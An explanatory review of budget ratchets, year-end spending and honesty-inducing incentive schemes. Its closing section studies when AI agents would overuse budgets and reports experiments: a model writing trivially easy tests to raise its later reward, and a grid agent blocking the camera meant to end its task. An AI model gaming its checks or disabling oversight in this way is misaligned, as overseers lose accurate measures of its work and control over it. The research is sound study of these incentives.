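Suppose a department has a budget of 100 and, near the end of the year, has spent only the 80 it needed. Its head could spend the other 20 on new furniture, which the staff would like but don't need.

If the 20 will expire and the superior has already fixed next year's budget at 100, the department gives up nothing by buying the furniture. The same is true if the department may carry the 20 over but the superior uses this year's spending as the baseline for next year's budget. If the department skips the furniture, it will have a new budget of 80 plus the 20 it saved. If it buys the furniture, it will have a new budget of 100. Either way, it can spend 100 next year.

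| Why the department spends the spare 20 | If it may carry money over | If the superior fixes next year's budget in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent money expires | This reason disappears | This reason remains |
| Low spending lowers the baseline | This reason remains | This reason disappears |

A department that can carry money over and has a fixed budget of 100 will have 120 next year if it skips the furniture, so buying it costs the full 20. Carryover still helps a little if the next budget falls by only part of the unspent amount. If spending 80 cuts the next budget to 90, a department that saves the 20 will have 110 next year instead of 100, so the furniture costs it 10.

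Eichenauer (2016), in *December fever in public finance*, points out that neither reason explains why departments would spend the money late, since the department could have bought the furniture in the third month. A rush happens only if something also makes departments hold money back earlier in the year.

Studies of year-end spending can easily miss the ratchet effect. A superior who looks only at the annual total will treat furniture bought in the third month the same as furniture bought in the twelfth. A department could therefore protect its baseline by employing one more person than it needs all year, with no unusual rise in spending at year-end.

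### The last week of the American federal year

The best-known evidence comes from American federal contracts. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of the year, or almost 9 percent of the year's procurement spending.

An agency can produce a spike of this size by holding back a little each week. If it spends 7 percent less than an even weekly share of its budget for 51 weeks, it can spend nearly five times its usual weekly amount in the last week.

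To find out whether the late money was well spent, Liebman and Mahoney matched contracts for information-technology projects with the government's own ratings of them. Projects contracted in the last week had substantially lower ratings on average, as we would expect if officials were choosing from whatever was ready to sign. However, difficult projects may also take longer to arrange and so more often end up in the last week. Departments that all buy at once may also have to compete for the same suppliers. Baumann and Klymak investigate this possibility in *Do governments crowd out governments?*, using the spending of British embassies.

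In Liebman and Mahoney's model, the year-end rush results from caution. An agency does not know what emergencies will arise and cannot overspend, so it builds up a reserve in the early months. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve before the money expires. Suppose an agency has 120 for the year and spends 9 a month for eleven months, holding back 1 each month. It enters the last month with 21, more than twice its usual spending. The early caution was sensible, but the agency now has only a month to find good uses for the money.

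In this model, the agency would stop rushing to spend if it could carry money over. It would build up one reserve and keep it from year to year.

The Justice Department is a partial test because it has special authority to carry over unspent money for later information-technology needs. Its year-end spike in technology spending was much smaller than other agencies'. Its late projects also did not show the usual drop in quality, though there were too few to prove much. This supports the view that expiring funds cause much of the rush elsewhere, although one department may differ from the others in many ways.

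The comparison is less informative about baselines. If Justice Department officials had expected Congress to cut their next budget by the full amount they saved, carrying money over would have gained them nothing. The small spike suggests they did not expect cuts that large, but they may still have expected smaller ones. The model does not resolve this because, as Eichenauer notes, it contains no ratchet effect. In the model, the legislature does not use an agency's spending to judge how much the agency needs.

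### When carryover did not stop the rush

Carryover had a less encouraging result in Britain, where central government departments could carry money over from the 1998–99 financial year. Baumann's *Putting it off for later*, a summary of a doctoral paper on year-end spending, covers the years from then until 2013–14. In every one of them, departments still spent more on capital projects in March, the final month of the financial year, than in an average month. The difference was usually a little over 50 percent.

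By the reasoning in the table, a year-end spending rush that continues even when departments can carry money over might mean that they were protecting their baselines. They might also have doubted that the Treasury would let them keep the money, which would lead them to spend much as if it expired. Such doubts would have been reasonable, since Britain later replaced full carryover with a more restricted version.

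Baumann prefers a third explanation, procrastination. Finding and managing good projects takes effort, so officials put it off. At the end of the year, their managers judge them partly by how much of the budget they have used, so they rush to spend the rest. This would explain why carryover made so little difference, since it doesn't make the work more pleasant.

Baumann also found evidence against the caution model in Northern Ireland, where departments spent more than three times as much on capital in the final month as in the average month. In data from 2008 to 2013, the largest spikes were in the departments with the most predictable needs, which should have had the least reason to save for emergencies. The comparison covers only the departments of one small government and may reflect other differences between them.

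Another difficulty is that, to reproduce a spike as large as the American one, Liebman and Mahoney had to assume that agencies are very bad at predicting demand for their services. Baumann calculated that the assumed errors were more than ten times those of professional forecasters predicting things like unemployment. Eichenauer replies that agencies that strongly dislike risk might hold large reserves even with less uncertainty than this. A single agency's needs are also probably harder to predict than a national average, though perhaps not ten times harder.

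The remedy depends on why departments spend late. If they procrastinate, Baumann recommends a charge on their spending that rises during the year, so that £120 buys £120 worth of goods in the first six months but only £100 worth in the last six. In a model fitted to the Northern Irish data, the charge raised the value of government spending by more than 10 percent. That estimate assumes that departments spend late because they procrastinate. The charge would also penalize a department that was careful and held money back for a real emergency.

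### Innocent reasons for spending late

*Do governments go Christmas shopping*, a paper from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, found that Estonia's government tended to delay spending it had more choice about, such as investment and military purchases, until its revenues were more certain. Spending on social security, education, culture and health care was not significantly different in December. Delaying spending in this way can still lead to hurried projects, even if no one wants a bigger budget next year.

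Late budget approvals can also cause a year-end rush. Suppose a department with an annual budget of 120 may spend only 8 a month until the legislature passes the budget, which takes six months. It then has 72 left for the other six months, or 12 a month. If contracts take several months to arrange, it will sign many of them in the last few weeks of the year. A rush caused by late approval should be larger in years when the legislature was slower, and fear of a smaller budget next year would not produce that pattern.

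Officials also have good reason to stay below budget until the final bills arrive. Overspending can have severe consequences, including personal liability for the official in charge, so it is safer to aim low and spend the remainder at the end of the year. A well-run office with up-to-date accounts can aim closer to the limit and will have less left over.

Eichenauer tested this last idea with payments by 27 rich countries to World Bank funds from 2002 to 2013. The countries' financial years end on different dates, which helps separate the effect of the budget calendar from that of the season. Payments rose at the end of each country's financial year, but much less in countries with more effective bureaucracies. The evidence for caution and for procrastination was inconclusive.

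A later version of the study, *December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer, 2020), found more support for caution as an explanation. Countries spent less at the end of the year when unexpected demands for money had arisen, as they would if they had already used a reserve. It also concluded that the end of the financial year itself causes the spikes. Egypt's spending also fits this conclusion. At the time of the EBRD's description, Egypt's financial year ended in June, and the government spent more than twice as much that month as the average for other months.

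The World Bank payments also show how a government can keep its budget from expiring without wasting money. The donor's finance ministry records the money as spent once it reaches a trust fund, but the fund can keep it and pay for projects later. Eichenauer compares these funds to savings accounts. The donor has officially spent its whole budget, which would also protect its baseline if next year's aid budget were based on this year's payments. The spike in payments could therefore reflect an effort to avoid expiry or to protect the baseline, and it may not involve any low-value spending.

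### Do budgets fall after underspending?

Officials have reason to protect a baseline only if their superiors respond to what they spend. Eichenauer wrote in 2016 that officials widely feared cuts, but that no evidence supported this fear as an explanation for spending. There was some evidence, however, on how budgets change after over- or underspending. In *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, Lee and Plummer (2007) studied the budgets of 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. They found that budgets rose more after overspending than they fell after underspending by the same amount.

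Suppose a district's budget rises by 60 cents for each dollar it overspends and falls by 20 cents for each dollar it underspends. If it overspends by $10 one year and underspends by $10 the next, its budget ends up $4 higher, even though its total spending over the two years matched its total budget. With adjustments like these, a district gains much more by overspending than it loses by saving. Where overspending is forbidden, a department has only the weaker incentive to avoid the small cut that follows saving.

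The lopsided adjustments may partly reflect real costs. A district that overspends because it has more pupils will probably need the extra money again, while one that underspends because a job was vacant will need its old budget once it fills the job. But Lee and Plummer found that the pattern was stronger for spending outside teaching, and in districts that faced less competition or where voters had less influence. Weak control over spending explains those differences more readily than growth in pupil numbers does.

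The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council suggests another reason why a department that saves might lose money. The government may need that money to rescue departments that overspend. If one department is 20 over its budget and another has 20 left, the easiest solution is to take the second department's 20 and perhaps plan a smaller budget for it next year. Saving therefore becomes riskier for careful departments when the government rescues overspenders more often.

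Revenue budgets can show a similar asymmetry. *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025) found that in the 50 largest American cities, when revenue came in 1 percent above budget, the next year's budget rose by 0.59 percent on average. When revenue fell 1 percent short, the next budget fell by only 0.21 percent. These figures describe how cities revise their expectations about income, so they do not show that a city department loses money when it spends less.

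Even the Texas study, which shows ratcheting, doesn't show that districts spent more because of it. The American contracts and the British and World Bank data can't show this either, because none of these studies compares units with the same expiry rule but different baselines, as Bojilov and colleagues compared salespeople under different goal-setting habits. The evidence that expiry causes late spending is therefore much stronger than the evidence that baselines do, though officials commonly mention both.

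### When firms rewarded the use of tokens

In 2026, staff at Meta and Amazon used more AI tokens when leaderboards ranked them by usage, a more direct incentive to consume than protecting next year's budget. Firms then imposed caps.

This episode is not evidence of a spending ratchet, because the reported cause is the leaderboard, not a rule that sets later allowances from past use. A high ranking is an immediate reward, so an employee would have the same reason to run unnecessary tasks to move up even if unused tokens never expired and next month's allowance were already fixed. The episode is closer to Baumann's account of officials who hurry to spend because their managers judge them by how much of the budget they have used.

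Caps prevent some of the waste, but they can also encourage it, depending on how a firm sets them. Suppose every team gets 100 million tokens a month and loses what it does not use. A team with 20 million left on the last day has the same reason to find a use for them as the department that bought the furniture. If the firm instead sets each team's cap at its average use over the previous three months, a team that needs 80 million now but expects to need 100 million later has a reason to use the extra 20 million now. It would not have that reason if it trusted the firm to raise its cap when it explained the coming work.

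## Which budget rules make honesty pay, and do they survive repetition?

In 1971 the Soviet government began introducing a bonus rule meant to make enterprises volunteer ambitious targets instead of bargaining for easy ones. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, worked out what an enterprise would do under this rule if it cared only about the current year. The rule is a truth-inducing scheme, under which a unit earns the most by reporting its honest forecast.

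### Paying for an accurate forecast

Under the scheme, a plant's pay rises by β for each unit it forecasts and by α, which is smaller than β, for each unit it makes above the forecast. Pay falls by γ, which is larger than β, for each unit below the forecast. Suppose α is 20 cents, β is 30 cents and γ is 50 cents, and the plant can make exactly 100 units.

| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment for actual output of 100 | Total |
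|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $24 | +$4 for 20 units above | $28 |
| 100 | $30 | None | $30 |
| 120 | $36 | −$10 for 20 units below | $26 |

If the forecast is below 100, raising it by one unit moves that unit from the 20-cent rate to the 30-cent rate, so the plant gains 10 cents. Above 100, each additional unit forecast earns 30 cents but adds a 50-cent penalty, so the plant loses 20 cents. The same reasoning holds for any rates where α < β < γ. Under the Soviet instructions, planners were to set α at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it.

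A real plant rarely knows exactly what it can make. Weitzman showed that its best forecast is then the one it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of meeting. With these rates that is 0.2/0.3, or two in three. If output is equally likely to be anything from 85 to 115, the plant should forecast 95, even though its average output would be 100. Its target contains 5 units of slack without any dishonesty. If γ were 40 cents, the best forecast would be 100, which the plant has an even chance of meeting.

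The superior can set the rates to fit its needs. Weitzman recommended setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the cost of being a unit short. A plant that makes a part for many other factories should face a high γ, because one shortfall can stop work in all of them. The plant will then promise less and meet its promises more often.

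The rates also affect how hard the manager works after submitting the forecast. A manager who values the effort of making one more unit at 40 cents will make it to avoid a 50-cent penalty, but not to earn a 20-cent reward, and so will make up any shortfall and then stop at the target. That makes output easier to predict, but the superior loses the extra units the plant could have made in a good year.

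The signs reverse for a spending budget. Suppose a department needs $80, and its head starts with a bonus of $50. The bonus falls by 30 cents for each dollar requested, rises by 20 cents for each dollar left unspent, and falls by 50 cents for each dollar overspent. The head keeps $26 by requesting $80, $24 by requesting $100 and returning $20, and $22 by requesting $60 and overspending by $20.

However, the head might prefer to request 100 and spend it all. The head would then get a bonus of $20, plus whatever the extra 20 of spending is worth to them. If they value that spending at more than 30 cents on the dollar, they still gain by padding. The superior can prevent this by raising the rates, but then has to pay larger bonuses to heads whose departments turn out to need little, which converts some of the slack into pay.

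Unequal bonuses are another problem. A plant that can make 200 units earns $60 under the original rates, twice as much as a plant that can make 100, even if neither works harder. Miller and Murrell (1984), in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, found that once planners care about how income is distributed among managers, there is no longer an optimal bonus rule of this kind. Soviet authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses. Weitzman warned that doing so systematically would defeat the purpose, because a plant that expects to lose a large bonus has less reason to reveal that it can earn one.

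### When units compete for the same resources

Paying for accuracy may not be enough when a forecast also determines who gets money or equipment. Suppose head office has one machine, which would add $60 to division A's profit or $40 to division B's. Only the divisions know these figures, and head office gives the machine to whichever reports the higher one. If both report truthfully, A gets the machine and B's head earns nothing. If B instead claims $70, it gets the machine and misses its forecast by $30. Under the three rates above, now applied to dollars of profit, B's head earns $21 for the forecast and pays a $15 penalty, for a net gain of $6.

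In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of semi-independent units to report accurately and act as one team. In a common form of the Groves mechanism, each division head's score is the division's actual profit plus the profit that the other divisions forecast under head office's plan. If B reports honestly, A gets the machine and B's score is 60. If B claims 70 and gets the machine, B's score is only the 40 it earns. A has no reason to understate either, since losing the machine to B would cut A's score from 60 to 40.

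Each division does best by reporting honestly, even if the other division lies. Paying divisions according to their scores is expensive because head office counts the same profit more than once. To reduce this expense, head office can subtract from each score an amount that the division cannot influence.

The rule is vulnerable to collusion. If A reports 90 instead of 60, it still gets the machine and its own score stays at 60, but B's score rises to 90. The two heads can therefore agree to inflate each other's scores and share the extra pay. Divisions that deal with each other every year have many chances to reciprocate.

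Head office could prevent this by using A's actual profit in B's score. But B's best report would then depend on whether A was telling the truth. If A foolishly reported only 30, an honest B would get the machine and the firm would earn 40 instead of 60. B would do better to report less than 30 so that A got the machine.

### Truth-inducing pay in the laboratory

In *Participative Budgeting*, Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) had participants set their own targets for a production task. They paid some under a truth-inducing scheme and others under a scheme that rewarded low targets, and they varied whether the superior knew what a participant could produce. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior did not know, but about the same under both schemes when the superior did. Participants may have been reluctant to set a target that the superior could see was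 too low, which fits the social pressure that Young found in 1985.

In a separate experiment the same year, summarised by Stevens, Waller found that switching to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants. Weitzman's model may explain this. In the example above, a plant that dislikes risk will forecast less than 95 because it wants more protection against the 50-cent penalty. The superior then can't work out the plant's expected output from its forecast without knowing how much the plant dislikes risk.

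These experiments count a cautious target as slack, even if it is the participant's best choice under the scheme. Early evidence that risk-averse people create more slack was also limited, and *Risk Preferences in Participative Budgeting* (1992) still described it as preliminary.

Truth-inducing pay may also change how people think about slack. In *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, Hobson, Mellon and Stevens asked participants for their moral views at the end of a budgeting experiment. Participants whose pay had rewarded low targets built fairly large amounts of slack, yet on average they judged significant slack to be unethical, while those under truth-inducing pay did not judge it so. Paying for honesty may lead managers to see forecasting as a calculation, and they might then pad freely if the firm later dropped the scheme. The experiment did not test whether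 they would.

In a later experiment, which Stevens also describes, Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) set a minimum for each target based on the participant's past performance. This reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay did. But such a minimum can narrow the gap between target and expected output either by forcing people to set targets closer to what they can do or by leading them to produce less so that the next minimum stays low. The early experiments ran for at most three rounds, which gave participants little time to learn the second response.

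### When this year's forecast sets next year's terms

Weitzman left later years out of his analysis and acknowledged that the scheme did not eliminate the ratchet problem. His later model of moving targets can show how quickly honesty breaks down.

In the Soviet version, planners set a starting target and bonus, and the enterprise then chose its own target. A starting target of 80 with a bonus of $24 gives the same pay as the table above. If the superior moves next year's starting target halfway towards this year's forecast but leaves the starting bonus at $24, each extra unit in this year's forecast raises that target by half a unit and costs the plant 15 cents next year. The cost then halves each year, so at a discount rate of 10 percent the total is worth 25 cents today.

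The plant gains only 10 cents by forecasting a unit instead of producing it unannounced. It therefore does better to understate its forecast, even though an honest forecast would earn it the most in any single year. At these rates, honest forecasting remains the plant's best choice only if the superior moves the starting target by no more than 5 percent of the gap each year.

The superior could set α at zero, so that a surprise unit earns nothing. Forecasting the unit would then be worth 30 cents now and cost 25 cents later, so an honest forecast would pay again. But the plant would gain only 5 cents by making and forecasting another unit, so it would have little reason to make one that took much effort.

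Basing the next starting target on actual output does not solve the problem either. The plant still does best by forecasting the output it has decided to produce. But each unit again earns it 30 cents now and costs it 25 cents later, so it will plan to make fewer. If it can make 100 units and decides to make 83, it will forecast 83 and meet the forecast exactly, and the superior will get an accurate forecast without learning that the plant could make 100.

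The Groves mechanism has the same limitation. In the example, A loses nothing by reporting that the machine is worth 60 to it this year. But if head office uses that figure to set A's profit target for next year, A has a reason to report 45, which is still enough to beat B.

### Fixing the terms for several years

If a superior promises to ignore what it learns about subordinates' capacity when it sets later targets, they have no reason to hide that capacity. The Soviet reform went part of the way, because planners were supposed to set targets and rates for all five years at the start of each five-year plan. Weitzman expected the longer delay before targets were revised to make the ratchet problem much less acute.

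How much it helps depends on what the superior looks at at the end of the five years. Suppose the plant always forecasts honestly and earns 30 cents for each extra unit. The table shows how much of the 30 cents is left after subtracting the effect on later starting targets, at a discount rate of 10 percent.

| How the superior resets the starting target | Extra unit made in year 1 | Extra unit made in year 5 |
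|---|---|---|
| Every year, halfway to that year's output | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Every five years, halfway to the five-year average | 19 cents | 14 cents |
| Every five years, halfway to output in year 5 | 30 cents | A loss of 52 cents |

If the superior looks only at the last year, the plant can work at full capacity for four years but has a strong reason to hold back in the fifth. Using the average spreads this effect over all five years and leaves a reasonable incentive in each.

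All of this assumes that the superior keeps its word. The Soviet instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations, and Weitzman could not tell whether planners would leave the targets unchanged. A later attempt under perestroika to rely on five-year plans failed because bonuses still depended on annual targets. Matějka and his colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. In their surveys of senior managers, the case against a ratchet effect was strongest when long-term commitments were more credible. But firms that can make such commitments may also be better run in other ways.

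Fixed terms also go out of date. If a new machine raises the plant's capacity from 100 to 130 in the second year, the superior has to pay generous bonuses for the next three years. SF Magazine points out that employees under such a contract may keep meeting their targets while working well below their potential. The contract could allow for new machines, but it would also have to cover new competitors, price changes and anything else that might affect what the plant can do.

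### Setting targets from other units' results

A superior can update a unit's target without using that unit's past results if there are similar units to compare it with. If a branch's target depends entirely on the average results of nine similar branches, selling more this year does not change its own target next year. Some governments pay hospitals this way, reimbursing the average cost of a reference group, so a hospital that cuts its costs keeps the savings.

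Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect*, tested a milder version with data from 354 units of a government agency that helped the long-term unemployed return to work. They measured how much each unit's peers revealed about shared conditions. Where peers revealed more, the agency relied more on the peers' past results and less on the unit's own when it revised targets for 2008 to 2010. Managers in those units also had less incentive to hold back effort at the end of the year. This is the most direct field evidence for the remedy because it covers both the targets and the response to them.

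*Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2013) shows how superiors at the travel company with 376 branches combined the two kinds of information without a formula. Regional directors set sales targets after negotiating with branch managers. One manager said that talking about targets was mainly talking about justice, because people with the same work and resources should meet the same standard.

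Aranda and colleagues estimate that when a branch beat its target by 10 percent, its next target rose by about 7 percent. But if its old target had been 10 percent above its region's average performance, the directors cut that increase by about 5 percentage points. They seem to have concluded that a branch already ahead of its neighbours had less room to improve. Aranda and colleagues also found that when a branch's target was already demanding, a good year raised later targets less and a bad year lowered them more.

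IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) presents this as a way for supervisors to avoid the ratchet effect. The study does not fully support that claim, because it measured how directors set targets and did not test whether branches sold more as a result. A branch's own results still had a large effect on its next target, so a manager who was well ahead in November had some reason to slow down.

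Comparing units can even strengthen the ratchet. Meyer and Vickers, in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, showed that comparisons can improve or weaken long-term incentives, and that the overall effect on efficiency is ambiguous. Suppose a branch has an excellent year. If its neighbours did too, because a new airport opened nearby, the director can use their results to decide how much to raise everyone's targets, and relies less on the branch's own sales. But if the neighbours had an ordinary year, the director can rule out a market boom. The branch's sales are then better evidence of what that branch can do, so the director has more reason to raise its target.

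Peers can also agree to hold back together. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, judging workers as a group nearly eliminated output restriction until the workers could talk to each other. The paper also cites a sociologist's account of pieceworkers who had to pressure and coerce colleagues to keep output down. Two or three branches whose managers meet every month are therefore a poor basis for targets, even if the branches are very similar. Agreement is harder in a large group, but a superior may have to include less comparable units to form one.

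### Trust between the parties

Bol and Lill (2015), in *Performance Target Revisions in Incentive Contracts*, argue that some superiors have an unwritten agreement with their managers not to raise the target when a good result came from hard work or luck. In return, the managers do not hold back when the superior raises the target because the business itself has become more productive.

Such an agreement works only if the superior can find out why the result was good or believes the manager's explanation. Bol and Lill looked for signs of such agreements at banks in one cooperative, where each bank's board set its manager's targets. Boards adjusted the next target by about 60 percent of the difference between the result and the old target where trust was low, and by about 27 percent where trust was high. If a bank aimed for 7 percent profitability and reached 8 percent, its next target would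 be 7.6 percent with low trust and 7.27 percent with high trust.

These averages alone would make little difference to a manager who looked far ahead. Under the formula for a target that moves by a fixed fraction, and with a discount rate of 10 percent, the manager would keep 14 percent of the reward for an extra unit where trust was low and 27 percent where it was high. That gap seems too small to explain why managers in low-trust pairs slowed down after meeting their targets while the others kept going. The agreement offers a better explanation, because a manager who works harder in the last quarter can expect to keep almost all of the reward if the board raises targets only for lasting improvements.

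Trust costs less than a detailed contract and covers situations that nobody foresaw. But a manager can abuse it by presenting a lasting improvement as a lucky year, and a new board may not keep the old one's promises. A superior cannot create trust by announcing it. SF Magazine recommends openly discussing why results were good, which may help, but the bank data do not show that a board can use such discussion to turn a low-trust relationship into a high-trust one.

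### Carrying money over and starting from zero

For spending budgets, the simplest remedy is to let units keep what they do not spend. The Justice Department had a smaller year-end rush when it could do this, though British departments continued to spend heavily in March. How much carryover helps against a ratchet depends on whether spending the saved money counts towards the next baseline.

Suppose a department would always spend more if it could, and its superior moves each budget halfway towards actual spending. Without carryover, saving a dollar cuts the department's budget by 50 cents in every later year. If it can carry the dollar over, and the superior counts all its spending, including the carried-over money, next year's budget still falls by 50 cents. But the department also spends the saved dollar, so it spends 50 cents more than usual, and the superior moves the following budget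 back to its original level. The department has given up a dollar for 50 cents the next year, which is still a poor return but much better than a permanent cut.

If the superior leaves the saved dollar out of the calculation, the budget never recovers. The department gets its dollar back once and loses 50 cents every year, so it would still rather waste the money. Only a carryover rule combined with a baseline that the saving does not reduce gives the department the full dollar to spend later. But superiors then cannot move idle money to a unit that needs it more, and some units may build up large balances.

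Under zero-based budgeting, each unit has to justify its whole budget from zero, so spending 100 last year gives it no automatic claim to 100 this year. In principle, this removes the incentive to protect next year's budget by buying unwanted furniture in the last month of the year.

Under zero-based budgeting, reviewers still have to judge what a unit needs, and last year's accounts are usually the easiest evidence to get. A department that managed on 80 will therefore struggle to justify 100. The unit also knows more about its costs than the reviewers do, so it can pad every line of its budget. The reviewers can overcome this only by learning enough about the work to challenge the estimates, which in effect means paying for an inspection every year. A superior could save some of that cost by reviewing each unit in depth every five years and fixing its budget in between, but units would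 then have the strongest reason to spend freely in the year just before the review.

### Taking the budget out of pay

In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen proposes keeping budgets for planning but removing them from the formulas that determine pay. A manager would earn the same share of each extra dollar of profit, with no threshold, no cap and no bonus for reaching a target. A division head who earned 1 percent of profit would then gain nothing by persuading the chief executive to expect less profit.

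Removing targets does not necessarily reduce effort. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, participants made words from anagrams for seven rounds. They produced about as many correct words under a simple piece rate as with a bonus for reaching a target or outperforming others.

Weitzman had considered a similar idea in 1976 and thought it might work where nobody needed to plan, but he objected that planners in an economy with closely linked factories have to know in advance which factory will produce what. Jensen's proposal keeps the forecasts and removes the reason to distort them, but it doesn't directly reward managers for forecasting carefully. The Soviet scheme does, because a plant loses money if its forecast is wrong in either direction.

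*Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation* (Fisher, Maines and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which using the same budgets to allocate resources and evaluate performance eliminated slack and increased effort and performance. This contradicts the view that one number cannot serve both purposes. Slack probably disappeared because participants who asked for an easy target risked getting fewer resources. Spending budgets lack this tradeoff, since a padded request brings both more money and an easier standard to meet. When superiors did not use budgets to allocate resources, showing each subordinate's budget and performance to co-workers also reduced slack.

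Schatzberg and Stevens defended slack itself against critics such as Jensen, citing the extra effort that managers in their experiment got by allowing some.

Jensen's remedy also has a weakness when it is used year after year. The tyre workers of 1931 had no target in their pay formula, but they still held back because they feared a rate cut. A division head paid 1 percent of profit has the same worry if the company can cut the share to half a percent after a very good year. Jensen's rule therefore needs the same long-term promise as the others.

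It also does little to encourage honesty in a unit that values the budget itself. The manager in the earlier project example had no bonus and no target, but still padded to keep what was left over. A department head who wants more staff or an easier year has a reason to pad, however the organisation calculates their pay.

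## When would an AI system have a reason to protect its future budget?

An AI agent has a reason to protect its future budget only if what it uses now affects what it receives later, a larger allocation raises its later reward, and that later reward counts in what it optimises. It has no obvious equivalent of a department head's wish for more staff or an easier year.

Suppose a company runs an agent that uses 1,000 tokens to answer each customer question. It gets 80 questions on most days, but 100 on a busy day. The company sets each day's allowance at what the agent used the day before, and the agent scores a point for every question it answers. If the agent uses 80,000 tokens on a quiet day, it will have too few if the next day is busy, so it could score more by using another 20,000 tokens on the quiet day, even though it doesn't need them.

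This reason disappears if the company fixes the allowance at 100,000, or if every day brings exactly 80 questions, as in the case of the department that needed 80 every year. The agent also has no reason to protect a later allowance if training adjusts it only for the points it earns on the same day. It is then a myopic learner, in the same position as a manager about to retire.

Anyone who knows the budget rule and the work can check whether using more than necessary now would increase an AI system's later budget. It is harder to tell whether that later budget matters to the system, because this depends on the time scale. Within one long task, the system's early choices may affect its allowance for later steps. During training, its answers in one round may determine the conditions of the next. Over several months, operators may compare many models and keep the ones that perform best.

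### Incentives that training hides or reveals

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) called an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn to behave that way more often than by chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In the customer service example, the incentive to overuse is present because of the budget rule and the uneven workload, and the training method determines whether it stays hidden.

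The researchers tested which methods reveal such incentives by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In each round the agent could cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected in the last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated in the last round | 0.5 | 0 |

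Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation here resembles a department's wasteful spending to protect its budget, since both give something up now for better terms later. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should have learned to defect, and it failed the test if it mostly cooperated.

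Simple learners passed using REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The researchers counted only the reward from the same round as each action.

Many learners failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward. But when the learners were compared, one that had been cooperating was collecting the benefits of its earlier cooperation, so it was more likely to survive and be copied. Learners failed more often in larger populations and when comparisons were more frequent. They also failed when the researchers replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over several rounds.

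Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs without any second layer. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, even though defecting would always have earned more in that round. The agent failed only when it started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

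The customer service agent could make the same mistake. If it tends to use a lot for several days in a row, its high-use days will often begin with a large allowance and end with a good score. A method that averages the scores for each level of use would then attribute to today's high use a benefit that came from yesterday's.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment after every round, so that a learner's cooperation helped whichever learner came next. Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the simple learners, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. But learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time in small populations with a comparison after every round.

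In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training produced accurate recommendations sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Swapping did little to slow these changes. The researchers thought it unsuitable because the copies became different from one another, so the best recommendations in one might be wrong in another. A company that based each agent's allowance on another agent's use would face a similar difficulty if the agents did different work.

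### Within one long task

Developers who train an agent for a long task usually want its early steps to count towards the final result. *EPO* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, does this by giving a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the task and applying it to every turn without a discount. If the agent's early use of its budget affects a later allowance within the task, the final reward therefore counts in full for those early turns.

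Suppose a task has three stages that need 20,000, 20,000 and 50,000 tokens. The agent gets 50,000 for the first stage, and for each later stage it gets whatever it used in the one before. An agent that uses only what it needs reaches the last stage with 20,000 tokens and fails, while one that uses 50,000 in every stage succeeds. Training will then make the early waste more likely, because the reward for success also goes to the turns that wasted tokens.

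Another experiment tested whether a language model would learn to make a later step of its own task easier. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned one reward for valid and correct tests and another for passing them, but neither depended on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

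Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credited the tests with the later reward for the code, produced tests that were correct but very easy to pass. In some sets, every test had the same correct output. The model's measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When the researchers kept the same rewards but credited each step only with its own reward, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the separate tests.

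This resembles a plant manager setting a low target and then beating it. It shows that later reward can shape an earlier choice, though the model was making a standard easier to meet and had no budget to protect. The setting was also artificial. It had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

In a simpler experiment, an agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block it and score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but an agent that optimised only its next step did not. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an agent trained with their method has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

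Agents trained this way still need some guidance about the future, so an overseer rewards steps that seem useful for later. That guidance could restore the incentive to overuse the budget. If the overseer approves when the customer service agent keeps its allowance high, even an agent that optimises only its current reward will learn to keep it high.

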